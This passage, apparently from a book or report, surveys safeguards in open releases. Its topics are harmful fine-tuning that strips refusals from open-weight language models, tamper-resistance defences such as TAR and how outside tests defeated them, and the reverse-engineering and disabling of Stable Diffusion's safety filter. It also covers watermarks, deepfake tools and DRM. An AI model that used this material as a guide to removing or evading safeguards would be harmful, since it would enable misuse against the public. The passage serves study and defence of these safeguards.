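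Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though by less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 afterward. Someone who adapts a model for honest work and then publishes it may unknowingly release a model with weakened refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a developer's own assistant training makes a model easier or harder to tamper with, and the results differed between model families. After tampering, the finished Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions. The finished Qwen3-4B, for example, had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The finished Llama 3 models were usually slightly more harmful than their base versions. They refused about as often but wrote better answers, so a high score can reflect a capable model as well as weak refusal.

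The starting points differed as well. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone had touched it, so an attacker had much less to remove.

Models of this size are small by current standards. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues applied one simple kind of harmful fine-tuning, with only 64 examples, to two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that refusals are harder to remove from larger models.

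A case from September 2026 involves GLM-5.3, a far more capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build working attacks on software by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so competes with open ones. They spent about 2,200 GPU hours, or $4,400, weakening the model's refusals, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, although Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200. ITmedia reports that the altered model refused only 2 to 12 per cent of harmful requests on three standard tests. It matched the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few per cent on some hacking tests.

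Either figure is much higher than the sums from 2023, but a criminal group or a company could easily pay it. People who download an altered copy pay nothing.

### Self-destructing models

The standard methods of teaching refusals were designed for closed models, whose users can only type requests. Researchers who want refusals to survive in published weights have had to change the goal of training from producing a model that behaves well now to producing one that will still behave well after someone else trains it further.

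Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed an early version in 2023 under the name "self-destructing models". They wanted to publish a model that people could easily fine-tune for useful tasks but that would be a poor starting point for a harmful one. Their method runs one training process inside another. The inner process simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forbidden task. The outer process measures how well that worked and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt will work less well. It also trains the model to stay good at permitted tasks.

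The experiment used BERT, a small language model of an older type. The permitted task was to identify people's professions from text, and the forbidden one was to identify their gender. The method largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender, and it did not harm the model's performance on professions. However, BERT sorts text into categories and doesn't hold conversations, and nobody had yet shown that the idea worked on a chat model.

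### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to modern language models with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They used it to protect both ordinary refusals and a restriction on knowledge meant to leave the model unable to answer expert questions on subjects such as biological weapons.

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. Training then repeats the following steps:

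1. In the inner loop, the computer picks a simulated attack from a prepared collection and fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps.
2. It measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become. This is the tamper-resistance loss.
3. It repeats this for other simulated attacks and averages the results.
4. It measures how far the unattacked model has drifted from its normal abilities. This is the retain loss.
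5. In the outer loop, it changes the original weights slightly so as to reduce both losses, and then starts again.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, and the retain loss, L_retain, respectively. If λ₁ is too large, the model may be impossible to misuse only because it is no longer useful for anything.

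Step 5 requires calculating how a change in the original weights would affect the copy after the attack. Tracing that effect through every step of fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift d, with attack(θ) = θ + d. It then works out which changes would make the shifted weights safer and applies those changes to the original weights. This shortcut ignores the fact that the attack would produce a different shift from different starting weights.

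The choice of tamper-resistance loss turned out to be crucial. Henderson's group had simply tried to make the attacker's own loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, the model learned to resist the first few steps of each simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They got much better results for restricted knowledge by aiming for high entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

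H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible next words, and p is the probability that the model gives to each. If the model gives one word a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If it gives four words a probability of 1/4 each, the entropy is 2 bits. TAR trains the weights to keep this entropy high on dangerous material even after an attack, so that the model can only guess. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its own training. For refusals, TAR used a different loss, which rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

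The retain loss combines the model's ordinary error in predicting harmless text with the squared distance between its internal activations on that text and those of the model before TAR began. The second term stops the training from damaging useful abilities.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked their own models in up to 26 ways, many of which had not been used in training the safeguards. They reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, while earlier safeguards had broken down after a handful. They assumed an attacker with limited means, who might run about 500 steps. They excluded anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the cost of the original training, reasoning that such an attacker could build a model without safeguards from scratch.

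### When outsiders repeat the tests

A defence that withstands 26 of its designer's attacks may still fail against another. Later in 2024 Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and another method, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal signals for harmful text look like random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, repeating the original attacks with a different random starting number, or with ordinary changes to the training software or data, overturned the original conclusions. An attacker who fails can try again, so a defence that works in most runs offers little protection.

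In a review of open problems, Casper and colleagues found that designers across the field often reported that their safeguards withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other people tested the safeguards, the best ones withstood only several hundred steps.

TamperBench gives little reason to raise that figure. Of the five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Hossain and colleagues downloaded, TAR did best against malicious tampering, lowering the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the hardened model answered only about 18 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another method, CRL, preserved the model's ability and reduced the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26,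 but it made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' accuracy from between 38 and 46 per cent to between 7 and 9 per cent, and the average harmfulness score still reached at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

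These defences may never have been meant for such strong attacks, so Hossain and colleagues designed a weaker one, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, and adjusted two of the defences to resist it. Against this weaker attack, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, the score still reached 0.82 or more with every adjusted defence.

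The weaker attack resembles what happens when a business fine-tunes a model on customer messages that include a few harmful ones. A defence like Booster could be very useful to that business, but it won't stop someone who is trying to remove the model's refusals.

### Why longer training wears defences down

Zloczower and colleagues think the failures have a common cause. They examined 15 defences and concluded that each one is based on a limited view of what an attacker might do.

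Some defences make refusals stable against small changes to the weights by training the model to behave well at its released weights θ and at every θ + δ, where δ is any change up to some size r. If each step of an attack moves the weights by at most s, the defence covers the first r/s steps. After that, the weights may have moved further than r, into a region the training does not cover. The designer can choose a larger r, but an attacker can still take enough steps to exceed it, because r is set before the attack begins.

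RepNoise and similar methods are meant to damage the model's internal representations of harmful text so that an attacker has nothing useful to build on. However, they only affect the representations that exist at release, and further training can create new ones. TAR and Henderson's method train the model against simulated attacks of limited length, but a real attack can last longer.

The remaining defences set a trap. They let the attacker make the model harmful but try to ensure that it becomes useless at the same time. Let L_h be the model's loss on harmful answers, which the attacker wants to reduce, and L_c its loss on ordinary tasks. After one small step of the attack, the loss on ordinary tasks is approximately

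L_c(θ) − η ∇L_c · ∇L_h

A method called SEAM trains a model so that the gradients of its loss on ordinary tasks (∇L_c) and on harmful tasks (∇L_h) point in roughly opposite directions. Their dot product ∇L_c · ∇L_h is then negative, so when an attacker fine-tunes the model to be more harmful, its loss on ordinary tasks rises and it becomes less capable. But the gradients change as the weights move, and nobody can keep them opposed after release.

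To test this explanation, Zloczower and colleagues built six defences into four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, in three passes totalling 3,375 steps. They repeated this with three step sizes, which gave 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B with the largest step size, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

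"More harmful in all 72 runs" does cover some very small changes, the smallest of them 0.022, and a few attacks gave the attacker little of value. These results are all for the largest step size:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Ability at release and after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 and 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 and 0.501 |
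| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 and 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | No more than 0.069 | 0.425 and 0.378 |

Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal signals, failed completely. The attacked model was more harmful and more capable than the version its developer would have released. CTRAP uses a trap of the kind just described. The attack made the model somewhat less capable, but probably not enough to deter anyone.

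VAA trains the model more on the examples where its safety is weakest. On Qwen3-8B, the attack left a model that had lost nearly half its score on ordinary tasks and was only moderately harmful. On Zephyr, VAA's protection lasted throughout, but the defended model scored only 0.425 for ability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. The Zephyr result was the best of any of the six defences, but VAA didn't repeat it on the other three models.

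Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and used a single set of harmful examples. They did not test TAR or RepNoise, so their evidence against those two is the argument about limited attackers and the earlier study by Qi's group. They acknowledge that 3,375 steps is a limited budget. VAA on Zephyr might have failed with more steps.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences are applied to a model that still contains dangerous knowledge. To remove refusals, an attacker only has to change whether the model outputs that knowledge, which explains why so few examples are enough. One attack in the Safety Gap Toolkit used 51 harmful requests with answers. That is too few to teach the science of biological weapons, which the model had already learned from the enormous amount of text in its original training.

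A developer can instead try to publish a model that never had the dangerous knowledge. An attacker then has to teach it the subject, which requires suitable material and much more training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents about biological threats out of the training text and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

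They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models held up through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the amount of text in 2,500 novels. By their measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant as existing methods that developers apply after the original training. This is the strongest published result for any safeguard in an open-weight model, but it comes from the method's designers, and outside tests of other safeguards have found less resistance than their designers reported. TamperBench did not test filtered models.

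O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example because the model was connected to a search tool. If someone finds a technical paper on a dangerous virus but can't follow it, a filtered model may be able to explain the paper once it is pasted in, even though the model can't recall the contents itself. The filter's benefit therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in finding the information rather than understanding it.

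Data filtering also has to happen before training. Applying it to a finished model means training the model again, which costs far more than teaching it to refuse. Several groups have therefore tried to make finished models "unlearn" a subject. TAR's restriction on knowledge is one example. Dombrowski and colleagues note that fine-tuning can restore supposedly unlearned abilities. If a little training restores a whole subject, the model had probably never lost it, and the unlearning worked more like a refusal.

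Filtering training data should work best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few ordinary users would miss it. Biological weapons fit that description fairly well. Nudity fits it less well, as the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 found when they filtered its training data. Hacking may be even harder to filter. Fasano and colleagues point out that the skills that let GLM-5.3 attack software can also help people secure it. Removing everything a hacker could learn from would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming.

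## Published image generators and face-swapping tools

Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, has had three of the safeguards discussed so far: a filter on its output, a watermark and filtered training data. The company Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August 2022, and anyone could download its weights and code.

By then, copies without a filter were probably already in circulation. Earlier that month the company had given the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), which noted that the model lacked the filters of OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Somebody then reportedly leaked it on the discussion board 4chan, where people used it to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity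 Porn* dates the incident to 17 August. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the developers added the filter only three days before the public release, which would be 19 August. If both dates are right, the model leaked two days before the filter was added.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as "included by default" and told users that they could readily adjust it. Its stated purpose was to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user". By that description, the filter was there to serve the user, and it could do little to stop users who wanted such pictures. Mind Matters (2022) reported the same month that people could disable it.

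### How the filter worked

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a phrase into a long list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP gives similar embeddings to pictures and phrases that match, so a photograph of a beach ends up close to the word "beach". Rando and colleagues worked out the rest from the public code:

1. The generator makes a picture from the user's request.
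2. CLIP computes the picture's embedding.
3. The filter compares this embedding with 17 stored ones, each representing a banned concept.
4. If the picture is too similar to any of them, the filter blacks it out.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

similarity(e, c) = (e · c) / (|e| |c|)

Here e is the picture's embedding and c is the concept's. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold.

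Three more embeddings represent "special care" concepts, which make the filter stricter. Suppose the threshold for some concept is 0.20 and a picture scores 0.19, so it passes. If the picture also resembles a special care concept, the threshold might drop to 0.18, and the filter would then block it.

Like the drone planner, the generator finishes its work before the filter runs.

### A list published as numbers

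The developers published the embeddings of the banned concepts but not the words behind them, and they gave two different reasons. According to a line quoted in natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a discussion of the model's documentation, the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users from explicit content.

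Anyone can test a guess at a banned concept by computing its embedding and checking for a match, even though an embedding can't be directly converted back into words. People recover weak passwords from a scrambled password file in much the same way. The banned concepts were likely to be familiar words, so there were few guesses to try. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. They later learned that another organisation's public repository contained the list in plain text, which confirmed their results. The developers hadn't mentioned that copy when users asked what the filter blocked.

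All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts all described children. The list contained nothing about violence or gore, and the filter did not block violent pictures, including those of children. It also missed some sexual pictures, because it evaluates each picture as a whole and an explicit detail may contribute little to the result.

Better obfuscation could not have hidden the filter's failure to screen for violence. Even with a perfect virtual black box, users can try inputs and look at the results, and a few violent pictures are enough to reveal the gap. The secrecy also did not prevent users from removing the filter.

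It did hinder people who wanted the filter to work. A company building a children's app on Stable Diffusion couldn't learn from the documentation that it needed to add its own check for violence. In the same documentation thread, one user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, to be sure that it blocked certain things or to check whether it blocked too much.

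The filter sometimes blocked images that were not explicit. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of ways to make the generator itself produce less offensive material, considered the filter suitable for warning users but rejected it as a measuring tool because of its high rate of false alarms.

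Rando and colleagues recommended that developers publish how their safeguards work, keep a public record of known failures and give outsiders a contact for reporting problems. They accepted that sparing users from an explicit list was a fair reason to hide it, but thought the disadvantages were greater. This is the strongest argument for public code, because the people who inspected the filter found a serious omission within weeks.

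### From a default to an option

Most people who write programs with Stable Diffusion use Diffusers, a library from Hugging Face. Its early versions ran the filter by default. A copy of the library's change log on Safety CLI lists "more customizable options for safety checker" among the changes in a later release.

In later models, the filter was off by default. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to turn it on for version 2.1 and was told that the model's configuration did not include it, so users had to add it themselves. Another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, gives the same answer for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model that followed. Both threads explain how to attach the old filter.

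Unfiltered copies of these later models could therefore spread without anyone making a fork. This change affects developers who never think about filtering more than the existence of an off switch does, and they sometimes need the filter. The documentation of InvokeAI, a popular interface for running image generators, warns that models based on version 1.5 occasionally produce sexual pictures that the user did not mean to request.

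### Filtered training data in version 2

Rando and colleagues had suggested that cleaning the training data would probably prevent harmful uses much better than any output filter. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, removing sexual images from the data before training. According to the description of version 2.1 on Microsoft Azure, the automatic detector of sexual content was set to a "conservative" threshold, so it discarded doubtful images too.

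Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, wanted to prevent people from generating sexual images of children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes a message in which he wrote, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual). A model that can draw both can combine them. A company that keeps its model on a server can try to block the combination, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to leave one of the two out.

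Many users were furious and accused the company of censorship, as others had accused OpenAI. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that nobody stops a paintbrush from drawing anything. Creative Bloq quotes a user who thought the new model could not possibly be as good after losing so many high-quality images.

Some users were angry for a different reason. The new version was much worse at imitating named artists and drawing celebrities, and they assumed that the company had deleted those pictures. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque told The Verge that these changes came from the way the software encodes and receives data. Version 2 had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a similar model trained on a public dataset containing fewer artists and celebrities. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What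 Users Expected* instead says that the company removed most celebrity images and took the names of famous modern artists out of the labels. In both accounts, the artists' pictures stayed in the training data.

Mostaque told critics that they could undo the filtering by fine-tuning the model to put sexual content back, and compared the model to a pizza base that people could top as they liked. He thought adding content to a trained model was much easier than removing it. Users also expected the filtering to be undone, and one quoted by Creative Bloq told the others not to worry because somebody would soon restore the missing abilities.

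Filtering training data protects less against nude images from image generators than it seems to protect against biological weapons help from language models, because nude pictures are far easier to find than expert texts on dangerous viruses. Far more people also want a model that can make nude images, so many volunteer to retrain the models and share them.

The older models also remained available. AI safety specialists had pressed companies to stop hosting models that may have been trained on real images of child abuse. They later reported in IEEE Spectrum that version 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face, apparently in response to their questions. This did not affect existing copies.

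### Moving the watermark into the weights

The original Stable Diffusion release also added an invisible watermark to each picture. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, point out that this step depended on a single line of source code, so users could easily remove it. InvokeAI makes watermarking optional. Its documentation encourages people who share pictures online to turn it on, but warns that it makes files somewhat larger and that some users have complained about image quality.

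Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria tried to make the watermark part of the model. Meta presented their method, Stable Signature, as a way to recognise pictures made by open-source generators.

Generators like Stable Diffusion first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a part of the model called the decoder then expands into the full image. Stable Signature changes the decoder's weights:

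1. The developer trains an extractor, a separate network that reads a 48-bit message from a picture even after someone has cropped or compressed it.
2. The developer picks a message to serve as the signature.
3. The developer fine-tunes the decoder until the extractor finds this signature in every picture the decoder produces.

The last step minimises L_m + λL_i, where L_m measures errors in the signature, L_i measures visible changes to the picture and λ sets the balance between them. It takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images. Afterwards, the generator has no separate watermarking step for a user to skip.

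To test a picture, the developer counts how many of its 48 extracted bits match the signature. An unmarked picture should match each bit half the time by chance. If the developer requires at least 41 matches, the chance of a false alarm is

P(41 or more matches) = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in three million. C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose 41 of the 48 bits. The calculation assumes that the bits are independent, so Fernandez and colleagues adjusted the extractor to make this approximately true and checked it on real pictures.

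They also compared Stable Signature with the type of watermark in the original release. The figures are the percentages of bits that the extractor read correctly, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing:

| Change to the picture | Original type of watermark | Stable Signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86 | 99 |
| Cropped to a tenth of its area | 52 | 95 |
| Brightened | 51 | 97 |
| Cropped, brightened and compressed | 51 | 92 |

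Cropping a picture before posting it was thus enough to break the original watermark, even if nobody was trying to remove it. Fernandez and colleagues also tested another watermark added after generation, which survived these edits slightly better than Stable Signature. Stable Signature's advantage is that it is built into the model's weights.

They then attacked the model itself by fine-tuning the decoder to stop producing the signature. They found it difficult to weaken the signature much without visibly damaging the pictures. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own design, and tests of that kind were a poor guide to how well trained-in refusals would hold up.

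Attacks on single pictures did better in two cases. In one, the attacker had the original, unmarked version of the generator's compression network and could erase the signature while keeping the picture in good condition. Fernandez and colleagues call access to the original a strong assumption, because a developer need not publish it. But their experiments used the same network as open-source generators, and the unmarked version of that network was already public. To prevent this attack, a developer would have to mark a new model before its first release and keep every unmarked copy private.

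In the second case, someone who had obtained the extractor could erase signatures with even less damage, or add one to an unrelated picture to frame somebody else. The extractor is therefore the secret key that Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and the developer can keep it on a server. But a news site or social network that wants to check pictures must then either ask the developer or receive a copy of the extractor, which might leak.

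Stable Signature can also give every customer a decoder with a different signature, so that the developer can trace a picture to the person who made it. Extrapolating partly from tests with 1,000 signatures, Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could pick out the right user from 100,000 for 98 per cent of unedited pictures and 40 per cent of those given the combined edit in the table. At 40 per cent, someone who posts three pictures has a roughly 80 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) of being identified at least once. Two customers can confuse the tracing by merging their models, which randomises every bit where their signatures differ. An ordinary open-weight release gives everybody the same file, so its signature can show which model made a picture but not who used it.

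Later work has added little on tampering with the model. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) includes a chapter based on the Stable Signature paper and repeats that the signatures are robust to strong changes to the picture, which does not show that they survive changes to the weights. *CSGuard* (2026) proposes a watermark for this kind of generator that is harder to forge. Such a mark would protect people from false accusations, but its resistance to forgery does not show whether someone could remove it.

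### What the developers of a deepfake tool thought they could control

Some developers decide that a filter or watermark is not worth adding. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven members of an open-source project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. They included developers, moderators, people who helped users, and hobbyist and professional users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and their median time in the project was two years.

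The project's leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify deepfakes. Many participants saw no point in either because anyone could remove them from the source code. One leader feared that a filter would do harm. He expected someone to publish a fork without it and everyone to leave a community with ethical rules and moderators for one with neither. Others disliked the idea of forcing restrictions on people's own computers. One participant observed that server-based deepfake services could filter pictures because they had central control, which his project lacked.

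One participant disagreed and thought technical restrictions would stop many people, because those who want to make abusive pornography are often uninterested in how the software works and only very good programmers could remove the restrictions. That may be true until one of those programmers publishes a fork without them. Some participants also saw the difficulty of making a convincing deepfake as a safeguard, but the project's leaders were working to make the software easier to use and its results more realistic.

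The leaders felt that their licence, the GPL, gave them no say over how people used the software. Widder and colleagues point out that the leaders had chosen the licence themselves, although changing it would by then have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project".

They relied on community rules instead. A prominent public statement said that the software was for ethical uses and not for changing faces without consent. Anyone who discussed sexual material on the project's chat server faced an immediate ban. The leaders refused technical help to people making pornographic deepfakes and banned some who asked for it. The software was hard enough to use that this help was valuable, and someone who forked the project could copy its code, including any filter, but not the volunteers' time.

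The leaders were also concerned about their reputation. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. The project adopted a code of conduct partly to get GitHub to lift that restriction. Companies that host and index software can therefore influence a project even when its licence permits every use.

Widder and colleagues write that these efforts had "clear effects", but their evidence is mainly that users believed the developers were doing all they could. Interviews can show why developers left out a filter and what they expected to happen if they added one, but not whether people would have moved to a fork or whether refusing help reduced the number of abusive videos. The participants were also volunteers recruited with the leaders' help, from a project that Widder and colleagues chose because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics.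 Another deepfake project linked directly to a pornographic site where its users could get technical support.

Even in this project the rules had limits. One leader admitted that people making pornography would not tell him. Another sometimes learned about it anyway from details in crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because he needed the reports to fix the program.

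## Open programs that keep one part closed or remote

Some open projects publish most of a program but make its restrictions depend on a closed component, a secret key or a server. Film services, e-book publishers and game companies have tried this.

Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, judged that DRM is hard to combine with open-source software unless trustworthy hardware or a closed component enforces it. The closed component's maker must patch it as soon as somebody reverse engineers it, or works out how it functions from the finished program.

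Anderson worked on software protection in the 1980s, when hobbyists removed the copy protection from new programs for fun and raced to publish the results. He thinks companies could stop them only by putting some essential code where nobody could copy it. Some companies sold a dongle, a small device that plugged into the computer. The most advanced dongles carried out part of the program's calculations, so the program was incomplete without one.

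### A closed module in an open browser

In 2013 Google, Microsoft and partners including Netflix proposed a way for web browsers to play protected films. The browser passes the encrypted film to a closed component called a Content Decryption Module. Mozilla (2014), which makes the open-source browser Firefox, objected that such a module could never be open source because its purpose is to resist scrutiny and modification by the user.

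Mozilla adopted the system anyway. Mozilla's *DRM and the Challenge of Serving Users* explains that the other major browser makers already had it and that the older plug-ins for watching films would soon disappear. Netflix then accounted for a third of North American internet traffic during peak evening hours, and Mozilla expected users to switch browsers if Firefox could not play Netflix's films.

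Adobe supplied the module, and Mozilla designed a way to contain it:

1. A website sends Firefox an encrypted film. The file names the keys it needs but does not contain them.
2. The module requests the keys from a server, and the browser relays the messages.
3. The module decrypts the film inside a sandbox, a separate program that denies it access to the disk and the network.
4. The sandbox returns the result to Firefox for display.

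Modules of this kind usually collect details about a computer to tie a film to it. Mozilla's sandbox instead gave the module a made-up identifier that was different for each website. This protected the user from Adobe's module, which could still enforce the studios' restrictions on their films.

Mozilla planned to publish the sandbox's source code, and the studios could read it to check that it complied with their restrictions. But Adobe's module would not work in a sandbox that differed in any way from Mozilla's. Like TiVo's customers, anyone who edited the sandbox would have a changed program that could not be used for its purpose, because it could not run the module. People who built their own version of Firefox could leave the module out, include Mozilla's copy of the sandbox, compile one that matched it bit for bit, or negotiate with Adobe.

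Mozilla was describing a plan, so its account can't show how well the module protected its secrets. Anderson describes an older system, Windows Media Player, whose closed component was reverse engineered from time to time. Microsoft kept the protection working by repeatedly replacing that component through Windows updates. The code that managed the keys might be in the Windows error handler one month and in an obscure device driver the next. Apple also kept its protection working by upgrading iTunes when programs appeared that unlocked its music.

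The closed module also gave its supplier power over other browsers. According to Anderson, since 2017 browsers have needed a licence for Google's module, Widevine, to play video from services such as Netflix. He adds that Google stopped supplying it to open-source browsers in 2020, so that every new browser would have to be proprietary.

### Publishing everything except the keys

A year before Mozilla's decision, members of a mailing list at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, debated whether the module could be open source. Jeff Jaffe, W3C's chief executive, thought Sun Microsystems' DReaM project indicated that it could.

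Sivonen (2013), a browser developer, replied that a company could in theory publish the complete source of a film player and still restrict its users. Each build of the player would generate a new pair of linked keys and hide the private one in the finished program. A firm that the studios trusted would compile the player, and an authority would certify the public key. Film servers would then work only with players whose keys were certified.

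Ana could compile the same source at home, but her copy would have different keys, so no server would send it a film. The scheme would need a compiler that could hide a key even from people who had the source. It would also need special hardware if the studios wanted to protect the decoded pictures and sound.

Sivonen therefore thought the useful question was whether a player that Ana compiled could show the same films as anyone else's. He answered that it could not, because DRM assumes that users can't be trusted, and sending films to her copy would mean trusting her. He quoted the legal scholar Wendy Seltzer, who had found this flaw in DReaM. Anyone could write a player to Sun's specification, but it would get permission to show protected films only with proof that other people could not modify it.

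Mark Watson of Netflix largely agreed about the facts. He expected any open-source DRM to come with licence fees and rules that made it difficult for users to modify, which would conflict with GPLv3. He still called it open source. The two men disagreed about whether published code counts as open source if changing it makes it useless.

The DReaM project never settled how well such a system would resist determined users. Two days later, Sivonen called the project dead and wrote that, as far as he could tell, the major studios had never released a substantial number of films through it.

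### Open e-book software with secret keys

Readium LCP applies a similar idea to e-books. Copyright and Technology's *Readium LCP and Open Source DRM*, a 2016 article by one of LCP's designers, describes a public specification and a plan to release working code under an open licence. A company that wants its reading app to open protected books must sign an agreement to guard the secret keys it receives, pass compatibility tests and follow robustness rules. The robustness rules cover the whole app because the part that displays a book handles the unencrypted text.

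Companies that have signed may change the code if the result still passes the tests. Anyone who refuses to sign may use the code to set up a separate system with new keys. Readers may also compile their own copies, but without the original keys, those copies won't open protected books from a shop or library.

The designer was answering a commenter who thought open-source DRM would be much easier to break. He argued that attackers study the compiled program, which doesn't have to resemble the source. App makers can scramble the compiled program in several ways and vary it from device to device, so a method that works on one copy may fail on the next. Publishing the source might therefore do little harm, and it could help people fix security holes.

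This is a reasonable answer to the danger that everyone could reuse a single break, but it depends on how well each company scrambles its app. An attacker needs only the key or the text of the book, so scrambling may not be enough even if, as the article claims, nobody can recover the original code from a scrambled program. The designer expected LCP to be about as good as many existing e-book systems, and added that only time would tell.

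Audits also can't show in advance whether the protection will hold. In the 1990s Intel paid Anderson's group at Cambridge to spend two weeks attacking a DVD player with scrambled code. The group got about halfway, and Intel told customers that Cambridge could not break it. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, later spent a month on the code and broke it.

### Cheating after the release of Quake

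In December 1999 id Software released the source code of Quake, an online shooting game, under the GPL. Within days, some players were using altered copies to cheat. Carmack (1999), the company's lead programmer, acknowledged the problem on Christmas Day.

The game's server kept track of everyone's health and ammunition, while a program on each player's computer, the client, drew the scene and sent back the player's moves. Carmack explained in *John Carmack Archive* that a cheating client therefore could not give its player infinite ammunition. It could, however, reveal opponents around the next corner, because the server sent their positions slightly early to allow for slow connections. It could also aim and fire for the player with inhuman accuracy.

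Asking the client to check itself was useless because an altered client could still send the right answers, perhaps by keeping a genuine copy to produce them. The GPL also ruled out a secret check inside the game. Carmack proposed two separate closed programs, one for the player and one for the server. The player's program would compute a digest of the game, as code signing does, and report it over an encrypted connection. The server's operator would decide which versions to admit.

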